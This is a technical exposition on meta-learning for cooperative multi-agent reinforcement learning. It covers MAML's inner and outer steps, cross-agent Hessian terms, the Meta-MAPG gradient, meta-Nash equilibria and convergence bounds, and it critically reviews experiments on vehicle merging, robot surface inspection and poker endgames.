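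The table compares average scores over the two tasks, with probabilities capped at 0 and 1.

| Starting point | No adaptation | One step of size 0.5 | One step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 0.28 | 0.625 | 0.72 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 |

The middle row shows that $(0.5, 0.5)$ is not the best start for every step size. With a step size of 0.5, the team does better to lean towards one convention, which gives it a perfect score on task 1 and still 0.25 on task 2. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the best start has both agents choosing A with probability $1/(1+\alpha)$, or both choosing B with that probability. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this start approaches the pooled solution.

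A starting policy that adapts well can therefore score poorly before adaptation. Of these three starting points, the one with the highest unadapted score is the only one that can't adapt. A team in this game can also get stuck in a convention. Always choosing A earns nothing in task 2, but it is a Nash equilibrium there because no agent gains by switching alone.

Policies rarely reach a probability of exactly 1, so the trap is usually a matter of degree. If both agents choose A 90% of the time, six exact gradient steps of size 0.5 take them all the way to B. At 99% they need twelve. But in practice a team has to estimate the gradient from play. At 90%, both agents choose B together in only one play in a hundred on average, so a practice session of 20 plays has about an 82% chance of containing no reward. The estimated gradient is then zero, and the session leaves the agents' policies unchanged.

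How much lower a MAML start scores than pooled training before adaptation depends on the tasks. Beikmohammadi and colleagues trained on eight versions of a small gridworld that differed only in the position of the goal. The MAML start scored 0.51 before its inner step and 0.79 after it, while pooled training followed by the same single step reached 0.68. A run with no inner step, which amounts to pooled training, scored about 0.49, so here MAML did better after adaptation without scoring lower beforehand.

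*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025) tested MAML on a more varied set of robot-arm tasks. The starting policy did not solve the tasks until it had adapted. One gradient step clearly improved performance, but further steps sometimes made it worse, and the final success rate on unseen tasks was only 13.2%. Atamuradov compared MAML only with an untrained network, so the experiment can't show whether pooled training would have done as well.

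### The joint inner step

In a team, $\theta = (\theta^1, \ldots, \theta^n)$ contains the parameters of all $n$ agents. The agents play the same episodes and then take the inner step at the same time. Because they share a reward, concatenating their separate gradients gives the gradient of a single function, the team's return. A small enough joint step along the exact gradient therefore increases that return whenever the gradient isn't zero.

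A large joint step may not improve the team's score, because each agent's gradient is computed with its teammates' policies held fixed. Suppose that two agents earn 1 for choosing different actions, A and B, and that each currently chooses A with probability 0.4. Their expected score is 0.48. Since each agent's partner favours B, each agent has a gradient of 0.2 towards choosing A. A step of size 2 raises an agent's probability of choosing A to 0.8. The score rises to 0.56 if only one agent takes this step, but falls to 0.32 if both do.

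MAML partly accounts for this because the outer step evaluates the adapted agents playing together. If the agents regularly overshoot from a given starting policy, that policy will score badly in the second set of episodes. Some methods also correct each agent's update for its teammates' learning. Yan and colleagues define a "meta-Nash equilibrium" for the starting policies of agents with different rewards.

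The Hessian also gains a new kind of entry. With several agents it divides into blocks, one for each pair:

$$\nabla^2 J_i = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{\partial^2 J_i}{\partial \theta^1 \partial \theta^1} & \cdots & \dfrac{\partial^2 J_i}{\partial \theta^1 \partial \theta^n} \\ \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ \dfrac{\partial^2 J_i}{\partial \theta^n \partial \theta^1} & \cdots & \dfrac{\partial^2 J_i}{\partial \theta^n \partial \theta^n} \end{pmatrix}.$$

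The blocks on the diagonal describe how an agent's own parameters affect its own gradient. The others describe how one agent's parameters affect a teammate's gradient. In the matching game the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

for both tasks, so all the second-order information lies between the agents. When agent 1 chooses A more often, choosing A becomes more worthwhile for agent 2.

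Suppose the agents start from $(0.5, 0.5)$ in task 1 and take an inner step of size 0.5. A small increase in $p$ raises agent 1's adapted probability by the same amount and agent 2's by half as much, because agent 2 learns from playing with agent 1. The outer gradient for $p$ is therefore $0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 1.125$. The second term, 0.375, comes from agent 1's influence on agent 2's learning.

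If agents have separate parameters, code that simply differentiates the sampled gradient a second time will leave out these cross-agent blocks. The Hessian formula that Beikmohammadi and colleagues use has two terms. The first, which is all that such code computes, describes how the gradient estimate changes when the episodes stay the same. The second describes how a change of policy makes different episodes more or less likely. The cross-agent blocks come entirely from the second term, because with the episodes held fixed, each agent's estimate depends only on its own parameters.

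### Shared parameters

Many teams use one network for all agents. Yan and colleagues' vehicles share a policy network whose input includes the vehicle's index, so they can behave differently even with identical parameters. Yan and colleagues note that sharing parameters may rule out some good policies, though they saw no sign of this in their simulations.

Sharing parameters changes the size of the inner step. If both agents in the matching game use a single probability $x$, the return in task 1 is $x^2$ and its gradient is $2x$. From $x = 0.5$, a step size of 0.5 takes both agents to 1, whereas separate agents needed a step size of 1. The shared parameter's gradient is the sum of the two agents' gradients, and its second derivative, 2, is the sum of all four entries in the matrix above. A step size tuned for separate networks may therefore be too large for a shared one.

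Sharing does not free the team from the trap, even though one change to $x$ moves both agents together. The reward in Task 2 is $(1-x)^2$, which still has zero slope at $x = 1$. A large coordinated move would help, but the gradient describes only the effect of very small ones.

The term "parameter sharing" sometimes refers to a single network that controls every agent. *VA-FastNavi-MARL* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses MAML to train three robot arms to reach targets in a prescribed order. Its policy network takes in the positions of all three arms and outputs all three velocities, so it is in effect a central controller, and MAML's inner step updates a single learner. Results for such a system don't carry over directly to agents that must act on their own observations.

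### Dropping the second derivatives

First-order MAML replaces the factor $(I + \alpha \nabla^2 J_i(\theta))$ with $I$, so the update for each task is $\nabla J_i(\theta_i')$. It still differs from pooled training because it takes the gradient at the adapted parameters, so the team has to play, adapt and play again.

In the original 2017 paper, dropping the second derivatives sped up the network computation by about 33%. On an image-classification test with one example per class, accuracy was 48.07% without them and 48.70% with them, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper suggests that the second derivatives may be close to zero in most cases because the kind of network it used is locally almost linear.

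The case for dropping the second-order terms is stronger in reinforcement learning, because the Hessian has to be estimated from episodes and the estimates are very noisy. In Beikmohammadi and colleagues' navigation experiment, the inner and outer batches had 10 episodes each. Full MAML failed with Hessian batches of up to 200 episodes, with a median return of about 0.2. With 1,000 episodes the median rose to 1.51, although four of the ten runs still did poorly. First-order MAML reached 1.73 without a Hessian batch. The policy network had only 360 parameters, far fewer than a typical team's network.

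Beikmohammadi and colleagues prove that first-order MAML can converge to points where the true gradient of $F$ isn't zero, with an error proportional to the inner step size $\alpha$. More data does not remove this error, but it disappears if all the tasks have the same second derivatives at that point. In the gridworld, where a modest Hessian batch was enough, the full method finished at 0.79 and the first-order version at 0.73. When both had used 8,000 episodes per task, however, the first-order version was slightly ahead, at 0.73 to 0.71. The first-order version is the sensible default unless episodes are easy to collect.

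For a team, the first-order version also discards the cross-agent blocks. In the matching game, it keeps the 0.75 and loses the 0.375. Each agent still trains with adapted teammates, since they produce the second set of episodes. But it gets no direct credit for a starting policy that helps its teammates learn better, such as one that behaves predictably at first and so might help a partner work out the task.

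### Critics and mixing networks

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a predicted return from the team's actual return to make the gradient estimates less noisy. The predictor is called a baseline or, when it is a learned network, a critic. A designer who adds MAML has to decide whether to include the critic in $\theta$ and update it in the inner step.

The original MAML experiments carried only the policy over from task to task, and fitted a simple linear baseline for predicting returns afresh for each task in every round. *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026) instead shares starting parameters for the critic and for the layers that extract features from the input, while the layers that choose actions stay specific to each task. It updates the shared parameters with Reptile, a first-order method that moves them towards the parameters reached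 after adaptation. The argument for this split is that predicting returns is similar in every task, whereas the right actions differ. This argument is weaker for a team whose partners change, because the same situation may then lead to very different returns.

In methods such as QMIX, agents act on their value estimates and have no separate policy, so the inner step has to adapt those estimates. *Meta-Offline and Distributional Multi-Agent RL for Risk-Aware Decision-Making* (Eldeeb and Alves, 2025) does this for two drones that collect data from devices on the ground. Each drone has its own value network. In the centralised version, the team's value is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and both networks take their inner step on one joint loss. A plain sum has no weights, so there is no mixing network to adapt.

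Eldeeb and Alves also train from a fixed dataset, which they split into one part for the inner step and another for the outer step, so the adapted drones collect no new data for the outer step. This is possible because value learning can use experience from other policies. However, the outer loss then measures how well the adapted networks predict values on stored data, and lowering it doesn't guarantee a higher return.

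QMIX does have a mixing network, and *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) describes a single loss that trains it together with every agent's value network. An inner step on that loss would therefore change both the agents' values and how the team combines them. A designer could freeze the mixing network during the inner step but could not remove it, because the error signal reaches each agent through it.

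If the team must take QMIX steps on a new task, it needs the mixing network and access to the full state until it has finished adapting. Usually, it could discard the mixing network after training.

### Networks of separate learners

"Multi-agent meta-learning" also covers work in which the agents never play a game together. In *Dif-MAML* (2020), Kayaalp, Vlaski and Sayed consider a network of supervised learners, such as hospitals that each hold a limited number of patient records. Each learner has its own tasks and data and can communicate only with its neighbours. The method trains a common starting model to minimise the average of the learners' MAML losses, without gathering the data in one place.

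In each round, every learner first performs an ordinary MAML update on its own tasks, then replaces its starting parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. If two learners have reached 0.2 and 0.6 for some parameter and give each other equal weight, both continue from 0.4. Kayaalp and colleagues prove that the learners quickly converge to a shared starting model and that this model approaches a stationary point of the average loss, where the loss has zero gradient. In their experiments, the networked learners did better than learners working alone and matched a system with all the data in one place.

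The learners cooperate by exchanging parameters, but what one learner does has no effect on another's data or loss. They have no joint action or shared reward, and the Hessian in each learner's update has no cross-agent blocks. The inner and outer batches are also kept separate for a different reason than in a team. A supervised learner could use the same examples in both, but meta-training would then favour starting parameters that lead to models memorising their training data. A team needs new episodes for the outer batch because the inner update has changed its behaviour.

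Giving every agent the same parameters doesn't always suit a team. Two cooks who should divide the work, one handling onions and the other plates, may need different starting policies, or at least an input that identifies each cook.

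## Adapting while teammates also learn

When a team adapts to a new task, all the agents change their policies at once, so each is adapting to teammates whose behaviour is about to change. An agent with a fixed partner faces a single new game, but if the partner is also learning, the game keeps changing. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) studies learned update rules in this setting and describes a feedback loop in which one agent's update changes the situations its teammate meets and the rewards that teammate can expect. The teammate then updates in response, which changes the first agent's later experience.

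### Two correct steps that miss the target

Suppose that agent 1 sets a number $x$, agent 2 sets a number $y$, and the team wants the sum to equal $c$. The team's loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + y - c)^2.$$

Both agents have the same gradient, the error $e = x + y - c$. With $c = 3$ and $x + y = 1$, the error is $-2$ and the loss is 2. If only agent 1 takes a gradient descent step of size 1, $x$ rises by 2, the sum reaches 3 and the loss falls to zero. If both agents take that step, the sum jumps to 5, the error becomes $+2$ and the loss is still 2. A second joint step takes the sum back to 1, and the cycle repeats if both agents keep updating this way.

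With $n$ agents, a joint step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the error by $1 - n\alpha$. A single agent converges with any step size below 2, but two agents need a step size below 1, and ten need one below 0.2.

MAML can't fix this by finding a better starting point. Suppose the tasks differ only in $c$. A joint step of size 1 then reverses the sign of the error without changing its magnitude, for any starting point and any task. The loss after adaptation therefore always equals the loss before it, and MAML's objective is the same as that of pooled training. With a step size of 0.5, the team reaches the target in one step from any starting point. In this game, the designer has to set the right step size, which depends on the size of the team.

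First-order MAML does worse because it uses only the gradient at the adapted parameters, which here is the adapted error $(1 - 2\alpha)e$. When $\alpha$ is greater than 0.5, the team overshoots the target in the inner step, so this gradient has the opposite sign to $e$ and the outer step pushes the sum further from the target. Full MAML multiplies by $1 - 2\alpha$ a second time, which restores the correct sign. A single agent would have the same problem only above $\alpha = 1$.

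One remedy is for the agents to take turns updating. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops algorithms that update one agent at a time and proves that, in the idealised version, the joint policy never gets worse. In the example, agent 1 would move the sum to 3, and agent 2's gradient would then be zero, so its policy would not change. However, each agent after the first needs either new episodes or a correction that reweights the old ones, and a team limited to a few episodes on a new task may not be able to collect more. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) instead has each agent take the others' updates into account when it adjusts its own step size. Either rule could in principle serve as MAML's inner step, since the outer step evaluates whatever policies the inner step produces.

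### The three terms of the Meta-MAPG gradient

An agent can also choose a starting policy that accounts for its teammates' learning. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the gradient for doing this and presents the resulting method, Meta-MAPG (meta-multiagent policy gradient).

Take the case of a single update. Agent $i$ starts with parameters $\theta^i$ and the other agents, its peers, start with $\theta^{-i}$. They play some episodes $\tau$, and everyone takes a policy-gradient step, which gives the adapted parameters $\phi^i$ and $\phi^{-i}$. They then play new episodes $\tau'$, and agent $i$ wants a high return $G^i(\tau')$ in those. Its objective is

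$$V^i = \sum_{\tau, \tau'} p(\tau \mid \theta^i, \theta^{-i}) \, p(\tau' \mid \phi^i, \phi^{-i}) \, G^i(\tau').$$

The derivation has three steps:

1. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities, the probabilities that agent $i$ gave to its own actions, and the probabilities that the peers gave to theirs. Write $\pi(\tau \mid \theta^i)$ for agent $i$'s part.
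2. Three of these factors depend on $\theta^i$. They are agent $i$'s actions in $\tau$, its actions in $\tau'$, and the peers' actions in $\tau'$. The peers' actions enter because each peer's update follows the gradient of an expected return, and that return depends on how agent $i$ plays.
3. The derivative of any probability $p$ equals $p \nabla \log p$, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The three factors therefore become three separate terms.

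With all gradients taken with respect to $\theta^i$, the result is

$$\nabla V^i = \mathbb{E}\Big[ G^i(\tau') \big( \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(\tau \mid \theta^i)}_{\text{current policy}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(\tau' \mid \phi^i)}_{\text{own learning}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(\tau' \mid \phi^{-i})}_{\text{peer learning}} \big) \Big].$$

The current-policy term gives the agent credit for early actions that lead to useful practice. The own-learning term accounts for how the agent's starting policy affects its own adapted policy, and the peer-learning term accounts for how it affects the other agents' adapted policies. When the agents update several times, the last two terms become sums over the later rounds.

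Al-Shedivat and colleagues introduced an earlier method, Meta-PG, in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2018). Meta-PG lacked the peer-learning term. A Meta-PG agent can prepare for changes in other agents, but it treats those changes as outside its influence.

The number game shows what can go wrong without the missing term. Both agents use exact gradients, so the current-policy term averages to zero. Raising $x$ by one unit changes agent 1's adapted number by $1 - \alpha$ and agent 2's by $-\alpha$, because agent 2 sees a larger sum and corrects for it. Multiplying each change by the adapted error gives the two remaining parts of agent 1's gradient. The table again starts from a sum of 1 and a target of 3. Since the agents minimise a loss, a negative gradient means that $x$ should rise.

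| Step size | Adapted error | Own-learning part | Peer-learning part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With a step size of 0.25, an agent that ignores the peer-learning part still moves in the right direction, though too far. At 0.75 it moves in the wrong direction. At 1 its gradient is zero, because its own step would fully correct any error if its teammate did not update.

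When a trainer applies full MAML to all the agents' parameters together, the outer gradient already includes the peer-learning term through the cross-agent blocks of the Hessian. When each agent computes its own meta-gradient, it has to account for this term separately, which requires its teammates' policies and learning rules, or at least a model of them.

In Kim and colleagues' fully cooperative experiment, two agents each control some of the joints of one simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, and share one reward. Meta-MAPG performed about as well as Meta-PG. The methods differ mainly in Meta-MAPG's peer-learning term, so the comparison gives no sign that the term helped. This is probably because a teammate with the same reward is already learning to help, so an agent has less to gain by influencing what it learns. Small inner steps would also make leaving out the term less harmful, as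 the first row of the table shows.

The paper's explicit ablation uses rock-paper-scissors, where the full gradient did better than versions that omitted either the own-learning term or the peer-learning term. But rock-paper-scissors is purely competitive, so an agent benefits from steering its opponent into a predictable mistake. The result is good evidence that the peer-learning term works as intended, but little evidence about whether a cooperative team needs it.

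### An equilibrium of starting policies

If each agent chooses its own starting policy, the choice of starting policies is itself a game. Yan and colleagues define agent $i$'s payoff in this "meta-game" as its expected return after everyone has adapted:

$$\Psi_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[ J_{i,m}(U_m(\theta)) \right].$$

Here $m$ is a task, $U_m$ is the rule by which the whole team adapts to it, and $J_{i,m}$ is agent $i$'s return. A meta-Nash equilibrium is a set of starting policies where no agent can raise its $\Psi_i$ by changing only its own starting policy. With a single task and no adaptation, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

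A gradient method can at best find a stationary point, where no agent's gradient points towards an improvement. Yan and colleagues prove that the stationary points and the meta-Nash equilibria are the same under two assumptions. The first is regularity. Each agent's set of allowed parameters must be closed, bounded and convex, and $\Psi_i$ must have continuous derivatives. The second, meta-gradient domination, requires a constant $C_i$ such that

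$$\Psi_i(\tilde{\theta}_i, \theta_{-i}) - \Psi_i(\theta) \le C_i \max_{\bar{\theta}_i} \, (\bar{\theta}_i - \theta_i)^\top \nabla_{\theta_i} \Psi_i(\theta)$$

for every alternative start $\tilde{\theta}_i$. In words, the gain from any change by one agent, however large, is at most a constant times the best gain that the agent's gradient predicts.

If an agent's gradient pointed towards an improvement, a small step that way would help the agent, so the policies would not be an equilibrium. Every equilibrium is therefore a stationary point, and this direction of the proof needs only regularity. Conversely, at a stationary point the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, and the point is an equilibrium.

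The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption. A similar property is known to hold in ordinary games under certain conditions, but Yan and colleagues assume it for returns after adaptation. It can fail even in the game from the previous section, where two agents must both choose A in task 1 and both choose B in task 2. Before adaptation, each return is linear in an agent's own probability, so the property holds. After an inner step, agent 1's starting probability $p$ affects both agents' adapted probabilities, so the return contains $p^2$ and is no longer linear in $p$.

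Suppose the step size is 0.5 and both starting probabilities must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which satisfies the regularity assumption. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the average adapted score is 0.5625 and both gradients are zero. If agent 1 alone moves to 0.6, the adapted scores are 0.68 in task 1 and 0.455 in task 2, an average of 0.5675. So $(0.5, 0.5)$ is stationary but isn't a meta-Nash equilibrium, and 0.5 is agent 1's worst available choice when agent 2 stays at 0.5.

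The first assumption is also hard to meet with neural networks, because their parameters usually have no bounds. Yan and colleagues drop the bounds when they switch to a network.

They also give a result for potential games, in which one function $\Phi_m$ captures every agent's incentive to change its own policy. If each agent's adaptation does not depend on the others' policies, the meta-game is also a potential game. Its potential is the expected value of $\Phi_m$ after adaptation, and any set of starting policies that maximises this potential is a meta-Nash equilibrium.

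The algorithm's gradient step doesn't meet this condition, because agent $i$ moves along $\nabla_{\theta_i} \Phi_m(\theta)$, which depends on the whole team's parameters. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this adaptation is coupled but still use the average adapted potential as their training objective.

The gap matters when agents have different rewards. In the number game, suppose that the potential is $-L$ and that agent 1 also receives a private bonus equal to $y$. In the ordinary game, agent 1 can't change $y$, so the potential can leave the bonus out. But once agent 2 adapts, its final number falls by $\alpha$ for each unit that agent 1 adds to its starting $x$. Agent 1 now has a reason to start low so that agent 2 ends up high, and maximising the adapted potential doesn't account for that. The driving experiment could have the same problem, because the potential includes how well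 the other vehicles keep their preferred speeds, but a vehicle's own reward doesn't.

A fully shared reward removes the gap. If $J_{i,m}$ is the same function $J_m$ for every agent, then

$$\Psi_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[ J_m(U_m(\theta)) \right] = \Psi(\theta) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Under any adaptation rule, coupled or not, the agents all score the same adapted team on the same tasks. The meta-game is therefore a shared-reward game, and the best possible set of starting policies is always a meta-Nash equilibrium.

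However, a common objective doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose there is one task with no adaptation, and the team earns 10 if both agents choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a meta-Nash equilibrium, since either agent would lose by switching alone. A common objective also doesn't ensure that agents compute its gradient correctly. In the number game, both agents had the same loss, but an agent without the peer-learning part still moved the wrong way.

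### When similar tasks speed up learning

Neither result indicates how fast a team will adapt, but two groups have proved bounds on this. *Meta-Learning in Games* (Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) mostly studies games whose state does not change, such as auctions, routing and poker endgames. *Multi-Agent Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to Markov games, which move between states as reinforcement learning tasks do. In both papers, the players usually face a sequence of games and use the earlier ones to choose where to start learning in the next. The more similar the games, the fewer learning steps the players need on average.

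The measure of similarity depends on the class of game:

| Class of game | Measure of similarity | Start for the next game | What the players approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | How close the games' equilibrium policies are | An average of policies from earlier games | Nash equilibrium |
| Potential games, including shared-reward teams | How much the potential changes between consecutive games | The final policy from the previous game | Nash equilibrium |
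| General-sum | How close each player's best fixed policies, judged in hindsight, are | An average of those policies | Coarse correlated equilibrium |

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared signal may coordinate the players, and no player would gain by committing in advance to ignore it. Harris and colleagues also cover Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. They treat these games as similar if the same few strategies are optimal in most of them.

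Cooperative teams fall under the second row, because when all agents share a reward, the potential is simply the team's expected return. For a sequence of $K$ games, Mao and colleagues add up the largest possible drops in potential between neighbours:

$$\Delta_\Phi = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_\pi \left( \Phi_k(\pi) - \Phi_{k+1}(\pi) \right).$$

The maximum runs over all joint policies $\pi$. Apart from factors that describe the size of the game, the average number of steps needed to come within $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium is at most of order

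$$\frac{\Phi_{max} + \Delta_\Phi}{K \epsilon^2},$$

where $\Phi_{max}$ is the highest value that the potential can take. A team that learns each game separately has a bound of order $\Phi_{max}/\epsilon^2$.

The bound follows from a limit on how much the potential can rise in total. While the team is away from equilibrium, each learning step raises the potential by at least an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$. When the next game begins, the team keeps its policy, and the potential drops by no more than the difference between the two games. Suppose that potentials lie between 0 and 1 and that each step away from equilibrium gains at least 0.001. A team learning one game from scratch may need 1,000 steps. If the potential drops by at most 0.05 at each change of game, the total increase over 100 games is at most $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$, so the team needs at most 5,950 steps, or about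 60 per game.

In zero-sum games, if the equilibria all lie in a region whose squared diameter is a tenth of the strategy space's, Harris and colleagues' bound on the number of steps improves at least tenfold when there are many games. They prove that a closely related bound for zero-sum games is nearly the best possible. Their algorithms don't require advance knowledge of how similar the games are, and if the games are unrelated, the players still get roughly the usual guarantee for a single game.

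Their experiments used two endgames that the poker program Libratus had played against professionals. They made 200 versions of each by varying the players' chip stacks, and ran 1,000 learning steps per version. Learning the starting point brought the players up to ten times closer to equilibrium than starting afresh each time. When the stacks grew steadily from one version to the next, starting from the previous version's final strategy worked best. When the stacks alternated between small and large or came in random order, an average over the earlier versions worked better. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025) describes such a warm start as path-dependent, since it depends on which games came before. The sum $\Delta_\Phi$ is also path-dependent. For a hundred gradually changing tasks, it can be small when they are sorted and very large when they are shuffled.

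Mao and colleagues tested sequences of ten potential games, each with two states, two players and two actions. Starting from the previous policy brought the players near equilibrium in far fewer iterations. They had generated the games by adding small random changes to the rewards of one base game, so the games were similar by design, as the theory requires. They also tried a larger cooperative problem in which four players track a target along a line.

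In these theorems, a team succeeds when it reaches a Nash equilibrium, which can be a poor standard for a cooperative team. In the matching game, a team that has settled on A in task 1 follows the theorem and starts task 2 by choosing A. That is already an equilibrium, so by the theorem's standard the team has adapted in zero steps, though it is stuck at zero reward. Averaging the equilibrium policies for the two tasks would have given the better start, $(0.5, 0.5)$.

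### Convergence of MAML itself

Mao and colleagues also analyse MAML directly for potential games. The tasks now come from a fixed distribution instead of a sequence. Each agent takes $T$ inner gradient steps, and the outer loop follows the full meta-gradient, including the second derivatives. They prove that the outer loop reaches a point where the gradient of the MAML objective has length at most $\epsilon$, after

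$$\frac{4 N L_F}{(1 - \gamma)\epsilon^2}$$

outer steps, where $N$ is the number of agents. The constant $L_F$ limits how quickly the meta-gradient can change as the starting parameters move. Earlier analyses of MAML assumed that such a limit exists, while Mao and colleagues derive it for a team whose agents all learn at once.

The proof requires the inner step size to be at most $1/L_G$, where $L_G$ plays the same role for the ordinary gradient. In the number game, this condition rules out overshooting. With two agents, $L_G = 2$, so the largest allowed step is 0.5, which lands exactly on the target.

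Taking more inner steps quickly weakens the guarantee. $L_F$ contains the factor $2^{2T}$, which is 4 for one inner step and over a million for ten. Each inner step can as much as double the effect of a small change in the initial parameters, and the proof assumes this worst case at every step. Real training may be much faster than the bound implies.

MAML may also reach a bad point, because a small gradient doesn't imply a high return. Mao and colleagues use softmax policies, whose gradient is very small when an action's probability is close to 1. A team that almost always chooses A in the matching game can therefore satisfy the theorem.

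### Deep networks and changed tasks

The analysis of MAML gives the policy a separate parameter for every action in every state, so a team that learns what to do in one state learns nothing about any other. A deep network shares its weights across states. This lets it handle situations it hasn't encountered, but it also means that an update for one situation can worsen behaviour in another, and the theorems cover neither effect.

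They also assume a finite number of states, that every agent observes the state, and that each agent knows the exact value of every action available to it against the others' current policies. In a real team, an agent sees only its own observations and learns only about the actions it tries. Mao and colleagues expect standard techniques to extend their results to that kind of feedback, while Harris and colleagues list it as an open direction. Even with full information, the bounds can be very large. The bound for sequences of potential games includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is $10^{12}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

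The result for MAML concerns the average score over the distribution the training tasks came from. It gives no guarantee for a single unusual task from that distribution, or for tasks from a different one. The results for sequences allow each game to differ from the ones before, but a large difference raises $\Delta_\Phi$ and can remove the advantage over learning from scratch.

The framework does not cover changes in team size. Mao and colleagues require every game to have the same agents, states and actions, so only the rewards and dynamics can vary. Harris and colleagues leave strategy sets that vary across tasks to future work. Computing $\Delta_\Phi$ requires evaluating the same joint policy in two consecutive games. If a team grows from four agents to seven, a joint policy for the first game has no actions for three of the agents in the second, so the distance between the two tasks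 is undefined.

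## Measured results of few-shot adaptation in teams

In the highway-merging experiment by Yan and colleagues, a team trained with first-order MAML needed only about ten gradient steps on a new task to match a team trained for that task. This doesn't show that MAML was responsible, because a policy from pooled training on the same tasks might have done as well after the same ten steps. A fair test compares meta-learning with pooled training followed by the same amount of fine-tuning (further ordinary training on the new task). Several of the multi-agent studies omit this control.

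### Gradient steps in a familiar game

Each task in the merging experiment is a set of eight weights, one for each driver already in the lane that the ninth vehicle has to join. Each weight sets how strongly that driver prefers to stay at 15 metres per second. The road, the physics and the number of vehicles are the same in every task.

After 1,500 rounds of meta-training, Yan and colleagues examined three test tasks in detail. When two patient drivers followed two aggressive ones, the merging vehicle let the aggressive drivers pass and took the gap behind them. With a third aggressive driver, it waited for one more vehicle, and when all four were aggressive, it merged behind the last. The researchers then ran a larger test on 50 random tasks with 100 starting situations each. The comparison team had trained on one different task before adapting, and the specialist team had trained on the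 test task itself.

| Average over 5,000 runs | Specialist | MAML, adapted | Pretrained on one task, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (total) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Smallest distance between vehicles (m) | 14.95 | 14.98 | 13.18 |
| Speed of merging vehicle (m/s) | 11.77 | 12.20 | 11.49 |
| Acceleration of merging vehicle, absolute (m/s²) | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Yan and colleagues also found that the MAML team gave a less comfortable ride, with a mean jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 0.6424 against 0.1169 for the pretrained team. However, they also report 0.6424 for the pretrained team's acceleration, so one of these entries may be a copying error.

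Six collisions against none is some evidence that the teams' collision rates differ. If the true rates were the same and every run were independent, one team would have all six collisions about 3% of the time. But the runs share 50 tasks and appear to come from a single training run, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The bigger problem is that the baseline team trained on one task and specialised in it, so the comparison may only show that training on many tasks beats training on one. Isolating MAML's contribution would require a control policy trained on the pooled tasks without MAML. The vehicles' network receives positions and speeds but not the drivers' weights, so this pooled policy would have to compromise between tasks. MAML might well beat it, or the pooled policy might also adapt well within ten gradient steps.

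The gradient steps also change how all nine vehicles drive, because the vehicles share one network. A real car can't retrain the drivers around it. The experiment measures how quickly a whole group finds a good joint policy for new rewards. That is a reasonable goal for a team under one owner, but the results are weaker evidence about merging among drivers who don't belong to the same team.

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based Cooperative Surface Inspection of 3D Uncertain Structures*, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024, Chen, Gao and colleagues simulated wheeled robots and quadcopters that scan the surfaces of unknown structures. The robots earn reward for each newly scanned patch and lose a point for each collision. The environments differ in the number, size, shape and position of the structures. The researchers drew 1,000 random environments for training and five more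 for testing, apparently from the same distributions, so the test environments were new but not out-of-domain.

The robots learned with POCA, an actor-critic method that gives each robot credit for its contribution to the team. The researchers added MAML to it and averaged the results over three trials:

| Method | Success rate in the test environments |
|---|---|
| MAML, then further training | 87.12% |
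| A path planner that does no learning | 76.6% |
| Ordinary training on the training set, then fine-tuning | 71.74% |
| Training on randomised environments | 68.54% |
| POCA without MAML or prior training | 60.16% |

The third method, which Chen and colleagues call transfer learning, is in effect the pooled control. MAML outperformed it by 15 percentage points, MAML's clearest advantage over that control in any of these team experiments.

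The comparison with fine-tuning is limited evidence. The fine-tuned team began with the highest success rate, but its success rate dropped steeply once fine-tuning started. All the learning methods used the same hyperparameters, and the drop suggests that these suited fine-tuning badly. A smaller step size might have preserved more of what the team had already learned. With only three trials in five environments, the results could also be partly due to chance.

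Adaptation was also slow. The MAML team's learning curve took about 4 million steps to level off, though the other learning methods took more than 14 million. Chen and colleagues describe this difference as a 70–75% gain in inspection speed, but it is a difference in training time, not in how fast the robots inspect.

An earlier version of the work, *Meta Reinforcement Learning Based Sensor Scanning in 3D Uncertain Environments* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2021), gives more detail about the training, which used 100 meta-training rounds with ten environments per round and 20 episodes in each. The researchers also tried seven ways for the robots to share their positions and velocities. Learning converged with only two of them, so the underlying algorithm was evidently fragile. The two versions have identical success rates for all four learning methods, although the earlier one describes slower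 quadcopters and a reward without a time penalty. The two sets of results should therefore count as one experiment whose exact settings are uncertain.

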